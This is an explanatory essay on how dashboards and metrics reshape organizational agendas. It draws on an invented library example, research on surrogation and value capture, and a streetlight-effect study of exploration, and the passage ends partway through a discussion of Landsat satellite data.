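# How Analytics Tools Change the Questions Organizations Ask

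## What does it mean for a tool to change the question?

A decision-support tool is software that gathers, displays or analyses information for people who make decisions. Examples range from spreadsheets to AI assistants. The most familiar is probably the dashboard, a screen showing a fixed set of regularly updated measures. Each measure is a metric, a number that stands for something an organization cares about. For example, a hospital might use waiting times to stand for good care.

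Organizations mostly buy these tools to answer questions they already have, such as which product sells or which road floods. The tools may also change the questions by affecting two activities that come before any calculation. Problem framing means deciding what the problem is before looking for a solution. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options receive attention. Faster arithmetic doesn't necessarily affect either activity, but a screen that every manager looks at first on Monday morning might affect both.

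In an invented example, the heads of a city library's nine branches meet every month, and for years they have started by asking who never comes to their branches. They share what they know about a housing estate cut off by a ring road, or about parents who think membership costs money. Then the library installs a dashboard that shows loans per branch, with an arrow to show whether loans have risen or fallen since the same month last year. A year later, the heads start their meetings by asking which branch is falling behind.

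That change could have several explanations. The library may just have a better answer to the same question. It always needed to know where people borrow most so that it could send new books there, but it used to rely on late and incomplete reports from the branches. If the dashboard improves only that information, the library's agenda stays the same.

A tool can also change the order of an organization's priorities. A library may still discuss both a branch with falling numbers and the people who never visit, but the branch now comes first and takes forty minutes, so the second topic gets only the time left before lunch.

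A redefined problem is harder to spot because people keep using the same words for it. The heads still talk about "reaching people", but they now mean raising loans at the weakest branch, so they propose more bestsellers and longer loan periods. They no longer see a bus stop on the far side of the ring road as a library matter, and a man who comes in every day to read the newspaper but borrows nothing doesn't count toward their goal.

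Finally, an organization can stop asking a question without ever deciding to. Staff no longer discuss the people who never come, because the screen has no row for them, the colleagues who used to raise the subject have left, and their successors don't know it was once the first item on the agenda.

These effects can overlap, and none of them is bad in itself. The declining branch may have been the more urgent matter, neglected for years because the heads enjoyed talking about outreach. The dashboard could also prompt a question nobody had thought to ask, such as why loans to teenagers collapsed at one branch in March. Saying that a tool changed the question only describes what happened, and it takes a separate argument to show whether the library is better off.

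### Before the choice

The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of where in a decision such changes can happen. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he divided decision-making into three phases. The first is "intelligence", a word he used in its military sense to mean "searching the environment for conditions calling for a decision". The second is design, which means inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and the third is choice, which means selecting one of them. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) quotes the passage, including Simon's remark that the phases resemble three questions from the philosopher John Dewey: what is the problem, what are the alternatives, and which alternative is best?

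The library's dashboard helps with the first of Dewey's questions, though people may more readily picture software helping with the last. Gorry and Morton, writing at MIT about the business computing of their day, give an example of how far a machine can take over noticing problems. In a simple stockroom with predictable demand, a problem exists when stock falls to a set level, the re-order point. A formula then works out how much to buy, and the order follows automatically. No one has to notice the problem, because the re-order point is itself a rule for finding it.

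The arrows on the library's screen are a looser version of that rule. When an arrow turns down, a branch has a problem, and nobody at the meeting has to argue that it does. People who have never held a library card generate no transactions, so the arrows don't reflect them, and anyone who wants to discuss them has to make the case from scratch every month.

Simon thought each phase contained smaller decisions, with their own noticing, designing and choosing. He called these "wheels within wheels", and they mean the phases don't follow a neat sequence. The library could therefore return to its old question as part of answering the new one. For example, while designing a remedy for the declining branch, the heads might send someone to ask the neighbours why they stopped borrowing.

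Gorry and Morton use a distinction drawn by Robert Anthony, a Harvard writer on management control, between operational control, which means making sure that specific tasks go well, and strategic planning, which means deciding the organization's objectives. Operational control needs detailed, accurate and frequent information, mostly from inside the organization. Strategic planning needs a wide range of information, much of it from outside, and can tolerate rough figures. Many companies at the time planned to build their whole information system from operational records, which Gorry and Morton thought was uneconomic at best and, at worst, the result of "a potentially fatal misconception".

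Loans per branch are operational records, produced when people check out books. The question of who never visits concerns the library's objectives, and answering it requires census data or door-to-door surveys. Better analysis of the loan totals would not help. Gorry and Morton observed that systems built on operational records left senior managers deciding much as they had before. The library example instead assumes that managers who receive operational data start asking the operational question. Gorry and Morton's framework makes this shift easy to describe but is not evidence that it occurs.

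Pounds had already studied the noticing phase in *The process of problem finding* (1965), a working paper at MIT's Sloan School of Management. The fullest account of how an organization directs that phase came three decades later.

### Limited attention

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) tried to explain why companies respond to some events and ignore others. He built on Simon's idea that people can attend to only a few things at once and that organizations influence which ones. Ocasio argued that decision-makers' actions depend on which issues and answers they focus on, and that their focus depends on the situation they are in. That situation, in his account, depends on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships distribute issues, answers and people among its activities.

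"Attention" here covers noticing and interpreting something, as well as spending time and effort on it. Organizations pay attention both to issues (problems, opportunities and threats) and to answers, which are the projects and routines they already have available. For example, a library with a well-practised routine for moving books between branches already has an answer to one kind of problem.

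The situations that matter most in this account are what Ocasio calls procedural and communication channels, which include such ordinary things as meetings, quarterly reports, cost accounts, customer surveys and budget requests. In his example of a committee meeting, members think of production problems more readily when they meet in a factory, and find it easier to challenge the prevailing answers when they meet off site. The documents in front of them, the agenda and the length of the meeting also matter. A dashboard fits this scheme as a document that is always available.

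To support the claim that situations steer attention, Ocasio relies on field experiments in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators watched people decide whether to drop litter in parks and parking garages. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. They littered even less where a single piece of litter lay on otherwise clean ground, or where someone working with the researchers littered in front of them. Imitation can't explain that result. Cialdini interprets it as showing that the single violation drew people's attention to the rule against littering. The experiments are good evidence that a small feature of a setting can redirect what someone thinks about, but they are much weaker evidence about a management committee, because its members have months to reflect and careers to protect.

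The rest of the article is a model assembled from earlier theory, and Ocasio says that it falls short of a full theory of how firms behave. It has lasted as a research programme, and *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024), which Ocasio co-wrote, was still mapping its open problems. The model also gives a reason to be cautious about blaming the software, since channels are only one part of it. Attention structures, Ocasio's term for the rules of the game, the players, their positions and the resources they command, determine which channels exist and whose issues enter them. The same dashboard could easily have different effects in two libraries if one director came up through outreach work and the other answers to a cost-cutting council.

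### Power without a decision

In Ocasio's model, the question about people who never come can disappear without anyone wanting it to. Political scientists came to the subject of missing questions by studying power, and in the cases they study somebody often wants a question to go unasked.

Around 1960, sociologists studying who ran American cities kept finding a small elite, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that both groups had chosen methods that settled the answer in advance. The political scientists studied decisions, looking at who proposed a policy, who vetoed it and who won. But a person can also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up for decision, and when this succeeds completely, there is no decision to study.

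Their main target was Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl had observed that a commission of prominent citizens never initiated or vetoed one of the mayor's proposals, and took this as a sign that the commission had little power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the same record could just as well be a sign of great power, if the mayor proposed only what he expected the commission to accept.

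A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) named the practice "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A closely related term, agenda control, means power over an outcome that comes from choosing which options reach the decision-makers. A committee chair can have this power, and so can a vendor who sets the default screen. Some researchers worry that AI systems that draft the shortlist could come to have it too.

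The two articles suggest different answers about whether the library's lost question belongs under this heading. The earlier one allows that people can dominate without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. On that view, a director whose favourite metric takes up every meeting could be exercising power while meaning no harm. Under the later article's stricter definition, power requires a conflict of values and compliance out of fear of a penalty. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate this with an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. If the man is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power over him, since the gun made no difference.

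Branch heads who have sincerely come to believe that loans are what counts are in the soldier's position, unlike a head who still wants to talk about the housing estate but keeps quiet because her branch's arrow is red and her budget is under review. The minutes of the meeting would look the same in both cases. So it seems safer to show agenda control case by case, by finding out who chose the measures and who lost by that choice, than to infer it from a question's disappearance.

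### Honest numbers

A tool can change the question even when nobody cheats. In the library case, every loan is genuine and every figure is correct, yet the first question asked at the meeting has changed. Cheating, which is what people who distrust metrics usually have in mind, is a real but separate problem. For example, a branch head could have staff borrow books on Friday and return them on Monday, which would raise loans without improving anything else.

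An auditor who compares loan records with what is on the shelves will catch the Friday borrowing but will find nothing wrong at the honest library, because its records are accurate. Tighter checks could even strengthen the shift, since it is easier to organize a meeting around figures that everyone trusts. The shift can also happen without what researchers call surrogation, in which people come to treat a metric as if it were the goal itself. A branch head can know that loans are a crude measure and still spend the whole meeting on them, because they are what the meeting is about.

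### What would count as evidence

If attention includes time and effort, as Ocasio says, a change in attention should leave traces. Meeting content is the most direct trace. A researcher can compare agendas and minutes from before and after the dashboard to see where an item comes in the order, how long it takes and what words people use for it. Spending can also show a change, for example if the library moves money from the outreach van to new stock at the weakest branch. So can hiring, if the library replaces a departing outreach worker with a data analyst. Calendars and work diaries show how people use their time, and may be the best guide to what branch heads do outside minuted meetings.

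Some of these traces are stronger evidence of a changed question than others. Talk changes easily, and a committee can adopt a new tool's vocabulary without changing its budget. Budgets and posts are harder to change, so a change in them means more, though it may come a year or two late. Asking managers whether the dashboard altered their priorities gives the weakest evidence, since people are bad at reporting on a question they have stopped thinking about.

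The vanished question is the hardest of the four effects to establish because, as in New Haven, silence has too many possible explanations. The library may have stopped discussing people who never visited because most of them now do. A researcher would need a record showing that people once asked the question, and independent evidence, such as a survey of residents, that the problem behind it remained.

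Buying a tool is weak evidence that the tool changed an organization's questions, because the purchase may follow a change in priorities or lead to no change. Suppose the city appoints a new director to reverse a fall in loans, and the director first orders a dashboard of loans. The meetings and then the budget change, but the priorities had changed before the software arrived. Gorry and Morton saw something close to this in early business computing, where systems work tended to serve "the strongest manager or the greatest crisis" and was justified afterwards. They also judged that very few of the systems installed between 1955 and 1970 had much effect on management.

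The most helpful evidence is a comparison with similar organizations that lack the tool. But libraries that choose to buy dashboards probably differ from those that don't, often in the very priorities under study. The comparison is more convincing if the two groups' priorities were changing in similar ways before the tool arrived, and more convincing still if someone outside the libraries decided which of them got it and when. For example, a county might install it in half its libraries one year and the rest the next because of wiring. A breakdown can also be informative. If the dashboard fails for six months and the housing estate returns to the top of the agenda, the dashboard probably displaced it. If the heads keep discussing the weakest branch, the result is harder to interpret, because the priority may never have depended on the dashboard, or a year of looking at it may have been enough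 to form the habit.

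## How does a tool redirect an organization's attention?

Comparing libraries with and without a dashboard could show that the tool changed their agendas, but not how. At least five mechanisms are plausible. Accounting researchers have tested one of them, surrogation, in experiments, while the case for the others rests more on arithmetic, history and observation.

### Cheap questions

An analytics tool usually speeds up only the questions its data cover. Staff then ask more of those questions, partly because each answer suggests a follow-up that is also quick to answer, and by the end of the week they have no time left for questions that require a visit.

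Suppose the library has a research team with 10 hours a week. Every question takes 8 hours, so the team can answer only one a week. Question A is which titles people borrow together, and answering it is worth 3 on some common scale of usefulness. Question B is why families on the housing estate never join. Answering it means going there to ask them, but is worth 10, so the team chooses B. Then the library buys a tool that cuts questions like A to 1 hour each, while B still takes 8.

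If there are ten such questions and each is worth 3, the team should drop B, because the ten bring 30, while B and the two that fit into the remaining hours bring 16. But the team may ask the best questions first, and later ones may repeat much of what the earlier ones covered. If each is worth half the one before, all ten bring only about 6 (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on), while B and the first two bring 14.5. Dropping B would look the same to an observer in both cases, even though it is a loss in the second.

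To keep B, the team must give up the third to the tenth A-type questions, so switching entirely to A-type questions makes sense only if those eight are worth more than 10 in total. If the first A-type question is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fixed percentage of the one before, that percentage must be at least about 84 per cent.

A team could easily miss the point at which it should stop using the tool. An hour on the first A-type question brings 3, while an hour on B brings 1.25 on average, so the tool looks like the better use of time. By the third question, though, an hour brings only 0.75, which is less than B's average. A team that judges by its first few answers will carry on, with no reminder of what B was worth, since finding that out again would take another trip to the estate. This is one way the streetlight effect can arise, in which people search where data already exist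 instead of where the best answer is likely to be. Researchers have also studied this effect experimentally.

Quick answers can also help with slower questions. If the loan records listed a few cardholders on the estate, the team would know whose doors to knock on first, and B might take 5 hours instead of 8.

### Colours, rankings and thresholds

A display can make a matter look more urgent without making it easier to investigate. A designer picks the level at which a figure turns red, and people in a meeting respond to the colour. If figures turn red at a fall of 2 per cent, they discuss a branch that is down 2.1 per cent but not one that is down 1.9 per cent.

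The arrows on the library's screen have a threshold of zero, so any change from last year, however small, produces one. If a branch lends about 1,500 items a month and each loan happens independently of the others, chance alone will typically move the comparison with last year by three or four per cent. A branch where underlying demand hasn't changed will therefore get a downward arrow about half the time. Nine such branches will produce four or five downward arrows in an average month, and the heads could spend forty minutes explaining them. The re-order point in Gorry and Morton's stockroom avoids this problem because demand there is predictable.

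A monthly ranking of branches always produces a problem, because some branch has to come last. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), takes an example from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, law schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or service to a local community. Afterwards, a school that kept to a mission outside the ranking formula fell in the rankings, and its donations and student interest then dropped sharply. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools reorganized their admissions and teaching around the formula, which depends mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Deans could make these changes without changing their minds about what a law school is for.

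The case of the United Nations' Human Development Index suggests that a ranking can set priorities even when no money depends on it. The index ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it published it with a long report explaining how grossly it simplified the subject. As Nguyen retells the findings of the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the index, governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their positions, although no concrete reward depended on them. Prestige is arguably a reward, however, and a government that rises in the ranking by improving its schools has done something worthwhile.

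A cutoff can remove a matter from discussion. An admissions officer can sort applicants by grade point average in a spreadsheet and automatically discard everyone below a set figure. The committee never sees the essay of an applicant who falls just short, so whoever sets the figure controls the committee's agenda.

### Taking the metric for the goal

It is hard for a branch head to judge whether her branch is serving its neighbours well. She can use the loan figure to answer a much easier question. If she does so and feels that she has settled the hard one, she has surrogated.

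Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this tendency and tested how pay affects it. They drew on attribute substitution, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's account of how people replace a difficult judgement with an easier one. In two experiments, managers were more likely to act as though a measure of a strategic goal were the goal itself when their pay depended on that measure alone than when it depended on several. A plausible reason is that several measures sometimes disagree, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

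Giving people a say in choosing the strategy can also help. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, separated deliberating about a strategy from choosing it. Managers who took part in the choice surrogated less, but the researchers were surprised to find no such effect from deliberation. If the result carries over to ordinary workplaces, a director who consults the branch heads at length and then picks the strategy herself shouldn't expect the consultation to protect them from surrogation.

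Choi and colleagues concluded that involvement in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong as a general claim, because their own earlier experiments had reduced surrogation by using more measures. In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, Bentley (2019) found that people whose pay depended on an imperfect measure distorted their decisions less, and surrogated less, when they could add a written explanation, even one that nobody could verify. A comment box beside the library's arrows would be a simple way to allow such explanations.

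In an online experiment reported in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) also found that performance-based pay increased surrogation. He randomly assigned 80 online workers, standing in for managers, to a company with a controlling or a flexible culture, and to fixed or performance-based pay. They then read a short case and made decisions. Culture made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence because each group had only about 20 people and a short written case can hardly reproduce years of working somewhere.

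Practical advice goes a little further than these findings support. *When Performance Goals Backfire* (Government Executive, 2019) relays recommendations from Michael Harris and Bill Tayler (a co-author of the Choi experiments) to involve staff in developing strategy and to loosen the link between metrics and pay. They report that doctors who help design a hospital's objectives can find the right course of action, often despite a particular metric. This is encouraging, but hospitals that involve their doctors may differ from others in many ways that could also explain the result.

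Removing the bonus may not stop people from focusing on the number. Tayler says in Roland Berger's *Making your numbers* that later research found people focusing on a number even without an incentive, once they understood that someone was collecting it. He also describes brain scans that showed more activity when people didn't surrogate (treat the number as the goal). This fits the idea that watching the number takes less effort than thinking about the goal, but the correlation can't show that extra thought prevents surrogation.

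Effort substitution, moving effort from unmeasured work to measured work, doesn't require surrogation. A library branch head may do it knowingly because her budget depends on loans. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* how hard it is to design pay for work with several parts when some are difficult to observe. The branch head hasn't forgotten the library's mission, so reminding her of it would do little good.

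### What the categories leave out

Someone has to decide what a tool will record before anyone uses it. Staff then fit what they see into the available fields, the software adds up the entries, and people further from the work receive the totals. Those people can ask why one total is larger than another, but they can't easily ask about something that had no field. Staff who notice that nobody asks about it may stop mentioning it.

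The historian Theodore Porter, whose work Nguyen draws on, gives an old example. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. An acre is the same size everywhere. A king who gave each of his soldiers one hide would give them roughly equal livings, while ten acres each would give some of them plenty and others too little. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, whereas a distant official could administer acres, and acres replaced hides as government became more centralized.

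Once the records are in acres, an official can use them to check whether every soldier received the same amount of land, but not whether every soldier can feed a family.

Sometimes the obstacle is that data are collected too early. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) reports that customer ratings shape bonuses, hiring and company strategy, but customers can rate only what they notice right away. A driver can say at once whether the mechanic was polite, but not whether he fixed the brakes correctly. Adding a question about the brakes to that afternoon's survey wouldn't help, because the driver doesn't know yet. The researchers asked whether some businesses would be better off not surveying customers at all.

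New categories can also give people a way to discuss something they had overlooked. In baseball, for example, pitch-tracking data helped analysts measure pitch framing, a catcher's skill at receiving a pitch so that the umpire calls it a strike.

### Hiring and routines

Once an organization has a tool, it needs people to run it. Managers advertise for experience with the software and hire people who are good at answering the questions it handles. They review its figures at every weekly meeting, then write training and promotion rules that refer to them. Meanwhile, the organization can lose knowledge it gained in other ways, as when an outreach worker who knew the families on a housing estate retires.

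Her departure changes the calculation in the 10-hour example. Suppose B takes her replacement 12 hours instead of 8, and answers have to be ready within the week. The team can no longer finish B in time, so its best option is to spend all ten hours on A-type questions, for a total value of about 6, even if each is worth half the one before. A switch that was a mistake when the team made it can therefore become correct later, because the team has lost the skills needed for the alternative. That loss could also explain why switching off the dashboard might not bring the old question back.

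Outsiders can also come to depend on a measure. Nguyen summarizes a history of American grading by the education researchers Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt. Early grading systems varied by school, had low stakes and were meant to encourage learning. Standardized grades later let students transfer easily between institutions and gave employers something they could read quickly. A teacher today may think written comments are more useful to students, but she still has to spend time on grades.

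### Value capture

The mechanisms described so far might leave an organization with less of what it wants. Nguyen worries that an organization might also come to want something else. He calls this value capture. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings present a simple version of those values, often a number, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

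His opening example is a couple with step counters who, on holiday in Europe, wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it didn't involve enough steps. He guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, and notes that they had no comparable device for counting those.

Using a step counter isn't capture by itself. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can aim for a number of steps, ask herself after a few months whether it is working, and drop the target if it isn't. She still judges the target by her own idea of health. People can also be captured without renouncing the original value. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as they always did but use the metric whenever they judge a particular case. The library's branch heads, who still talk about "reaching people" but mean loans, would fit this description.

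Nguyen accepts that there is nothing wrong with adopting a value from outside, especially by choice. People get most of their values from families and cultures, and many buy a step counter because they hope it will change them. His main argument is about whether a value fits the person who holds it, and it doesn't depend on autonomy being good in itself. He borrows from the philosopher Elijah Millgram the idea that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their life goes while they pursue it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, he was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control, and he flourished. People who take their values from an institution's metric can't make that kind of adjustment, because the metric has to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it.

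Nguyen therefore argues that designing better metrics won't solve the problem. A large institution needs numbers that strangers can collect, add up and understand without local knowledge, and those same features make a metric a poor personal value. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, focuses more on repairing metrics by choosing measures that match the goals and limiting their perverse effects. The two positions are compatible if an organization can use a well-designed metric without its members adopting it as a value. Nguyen thinks that is hard, because clear numbers are easy to trust, make success easy to recognize and save people from explaining themselves.

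The argument seems stronger for individuals than for organizations. A climber can tell that he is miserable. Nguyen extends the idea to groups if there are accessible signs of how well the group is doing, but in a large organization those signs are often metrics themselves. The library would need another source of feedback, such as complaints or resignations. It is also unclear how common capture is. Nguyen says research shows it is quite common, citing Espeland and Sauder's finding that most prospective law students seemed to care about the rankings directly. But Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions, and applicants who discuss law schools online may be more concerned with rankings than those who don't.

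Nguyen developed the idea further in *The Score* (2026), a book about games and metrics. 99% Invisible's podcast episode *The Score* retells the book's opening story, in which he absorbed his profession's rankings without anyone telling him to, became bored with his own work and nearly left philosophy. The book also describes narrow goals that widen attention. In a passage reproduced in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), Nguyen learns to notice insects, hummingbirds and the rhythm of a river by trying to catch fish. He writes that catching fish is the goal of fly-fishing but not its purpose. An angler can go home happy without a fish, but a branch head may not be free to accept a red arrow. Martin's *Book Review* (2026) quotes what Nguyen admits near the end of the book about escaping other people's scoring systems: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

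### What shared numbers make possible

The best reply to Nguyen is that large groups often can't act together without simple metrics, as one of his own examples shows. Humanities staff at his university wanted to defend their departments against budget cuts and needed a few specific demands to take to the administration. They settled on a 5 per cent increase in humanities posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work too, but the group had no measure of creativity that successive representatives could track for years.

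He calls the drawback of such an arrangement value swamping. Unlike in capture, the group helps set its own targets, but working at a large scale still excludes whatever people in different departments can't readily compare. He thinks this drawback can be worth accepting for goals like cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. A small group whose members know each other well has less need to accept it.

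Shared numbers also help people hold leaders to account. A library director who promises to "reach people" can claim success almost whatever happens. If she promises 500 new cardholders from the housing estate, even residents who know nothing about libraries can see whether she delivered. Setting this particular target would also bring the library's attention back to the estate. Removing the metrics might return the decision to whoever speaks best in meetings, which people who never visit the library don't attend.

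Michael Schrage, a research fellow at MIT, made a related case in *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a 2019 reply to Harris and Tayler in MIT Sloan Management Review. He compared the critics' claims to "blaming speedometers for drunk driving". He argued that serious leaders know a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, and that they hold themselves accountable for the metrics they impose on others.

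He is right that people choose metrics and should answer for the choice. But watching a speedometer helps a driver keep to the limit because it measures what the limit restricts. Loans are only a proxy for what a library is for, so a branch head who watches them closely may get worse at noticing who never comes. The appeal to serious leaders also assumes that they can still notice what their measures miss, which the surrogation experiments call into question.

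Nguyen himself proposes what he calls value federalism. People would pursue some values at the largest scale, some in smaller communities and some alone, just as countries make some laws nationally and others locally. A county could set all its libraries the same target for new cardholders and let each branch choose its other aims with its neighbours. Staff would still have to divide their time between those aims and a target that affects their branch's budget.

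## Does more data narrow or widen what people explore?

In the example of the 10-hour week, the library's research team drifted towards questions about loan records because those had become quick to answer. Data can also narrow a search even when every option takes the same effort and everyone reasons correctly. Suppose one branch opens on Sundays and its loans rise a little. The other eight branch heads see the rise on the dashboard and copy the idea. Nobody tries sending a book van to the housing estate, which might have failed completely or done far better than Sunday opening.

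The best evidence on this problem concerns which projects people choose, which is only a proxy for which questions they ask. A branch head who picks the van over Sunday opening may still be asking how to raise loans. Projects and questions are probably linked, since someone who spends a week on the estate is likely to come back with new questions, but the studies don't measure that link.

### A tempting second-best

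In their working paper *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised June 2025), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues modelled this kind of choice. In their numerical example, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. Everyone knows these odds.

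The game has two periods. In each, people take turns choosing a project and can see one another's choices, but they learn what the chosen projects are worth only when the period ends. In the second period, they can keep their project or switch. Any number of people can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15). With no data, everyone has to pick an unknown project in the first period. Spreading out doesn't lower anyone's expected return, so the five people try all five projects. The chance that at least one is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. In the second period everyone moves to the best project they have found, which is worth about 11 on average, so each person can expect a total of about 14.6.

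Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A person who tries an unknown project first gives up an average of 2.4 in the first period (6 − 3.6) for a one-in-five chance of earning 9 more in the second, which is worth only 1.8 on average. Everyone therefore takes the known project in both periods and ends up with 12, and nobody finds a project worth 15.

| What everyone learns at the start | Expected total per person | Chance that someone finds a 15 |
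|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 13.5 | 59% |
| One project is worth 6 | 12 | 0% |
| One project is worth 15 | 30 | 100% |

News of a failure leaves this group better off than news of a moderate success, because people avoid the failed project and still try the other four.

The 1.8 in the explorer's calculation is only her own expected gain. If she finds a project worth 15, the other four will move to it too, and their expected gains add up to 7.2. She gives up 2.4 to explore and the group gains 9, but she has no reason to count the part that goes to others. Each person would like someone else to explore, which economists call free-riding.

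By the same arithmetic, the information that makes five people worse off would help any one of them working alone. With no data, she can expect about 9.7 over the two periods. If she knows about the project worth 6, she gets 12.

The model assumes that people can't talk to one another and care only about their own earnings, but colleagues in the same building might agree to explore different options.

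### Five mountains

In December 2024 the researchers turned the model into an online game for 180 students recruited through the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics. Groups of five anonymous players looked for gems behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 60 per cent chance of hiding a topaz, 20 per cent a ruby and 20 per cent a diamond. In one typical version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Each person played 20 rounds of two periods and received the earnings from one round picked at random.

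The main version had 120 players and 480 rounds. In 160 of those rounds, players started with no information. In the others, they could see which gem was hidden in one mountain. It was a ruby in 160 rounds, a topaz in 80 and a diamond in 80.

When a round contained a diamond, groups with no information always found it. Groups that could see a ruby found it only 45.5 per cent of the time. They also explored 45 per cent of the hidden mountains, compared with 83 per cent for groups with no information. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference to any of these results.

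Seeing a ruby lowered group earnings by only about 5 per cent. The loss was small partly because a ruby in each period is worth slightly more than a single diamond. Groups that saw a ruby earned more than the uninformed groups in the first period, but lost more than that advantage in the second. A manager who reviewed the results after the first period would have concluded that the data were helping.

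The model predicts that nobody explores after seeing a ruby, but some players did. Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute the drop in exploration to free-riding, but caution played some part, since players who had avoided risk in a separate lottery task were more likely to take the ruby. A single-player version of the game would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The researchers varied how many players could profit from the same mountain, using 30 people for each variation. When only the first three to choose a mountain earned anything from it, seeing a ruby no longer lowered group earnings. It still reduced discoveries of diamonds by about 24 percentage points, although that estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard. When only the first player on each mountain earned anything, the effect disappeared, almost inevitably, because the five players had to spread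 out over all five mountains to avoid earning nothing.

### Genes that people share with mice

Medical researchers looking for the genetic causes of a disease face a similar search, with more than 19,000 candidate genes instead of five mountains. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. Scientists pursued that lead and didn't find the real cause, mutations in a different gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, were all weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, eight years before ABCA1, although the two diseases received similar numbers of publications.

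Two chosen cases are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues compared thousands of diseases using DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They counted a gene in the top 10 per cent of scores as a breakthrough, one in the next 30 per cent as a medium lead and anything lower as a weak lead. Then they sorted diseases by the highest-scoring gene scientists had found before 2000 and checked which diseases had a breakthrough by 2019.

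Their headline finding is that diseases with a medium early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads. That figure matches their estimate for diseases with more than 25 publications. In their main sample, which includes diseases with at least 10 publications, the gap is about 10.5 points. When they include every disease with more than five publications, the gap shrinks to about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

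They also report that the gap disappears for diseases that many scientists study, as the game with rival players suggests. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimate for those diseases is so imprecise that a large gap remains possible, and the results by number of publications seem to show the opposite.

A more basic weakness of this comparison is that some diseases may have medium leads and no breakthrough simply because their genetics are harder. To deal with this, the researchers needed what economists call an instrument, in this case something that affected which leads scientists found early but had nothing to do with how hard the disease was. Their instrument came from laboratory mice.

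Many human genes have a close counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study, and they appear in publications about 2.6 years earlier than other genes. For each disease, the researchers calculated what share of the candidate genes with mouse counterparts were medium leads. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Where the share is high, scientists who start with these genes are more likely to find a medium lead first, because of the mouse counterparts rather than anything about the disease.

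This method gives a much larger effect, a 60-point lower chance of a breakthrough, but the number is hard to interpret. It compares diseases that had medium leads with all others, including those that already had a breakthrough before 2000, which automatically count as successes. The instrument also may not be fully independent, because DisGeNET adds points for evidence from mouse experiments, so having a mouse counterpart could affect whether a gene counts as a medium lead.

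The timing of research provides more convincing evidence. After scientists found the first medium lead for a disease, the number of new genes they explored per paper fell by about 24 per cent of the average. The fall was immediate, and exploration had not been declining before. It also occurred in diseases closely related to ones with a known breakthrough, where scientists had good reason to think there was something better to find.

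The study gives good evidence that a promising lead narrows a search, but weaker evidence that the narrowing prevented many discoveries. Across the whole sample, a medium early lead was associated with a delay of 1.7 years. But some of the diseases with medium leads may have no breakthrough gene to discover. Among diseases that did yield one by 2019, the delay was about nine months, which is statistically indistinguishable from no delay.

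### Pictures of the whole planet

Abhishek Nagaraj, who co-wrote the streetlight paper, had earlier found a case in which data seem to have widened a search. In *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (2015), he studied how Landsat, the NASA satellite programme that began photographing the Earth in 1972, affected gold exploration.

NASA designed Landsat with farming in mind. Geologists then realized that its images showed large features easily missed from the ground, including faults in the Earth's crust, along which minerals often occur. The programme was meant to cover all land, which Nagaraj divided into 9,493 blocks, each about 185 kilometres across. But clouds spoiled some images, and the satellites' tape recorders often wore out early, so some blocks had no usable image for years.

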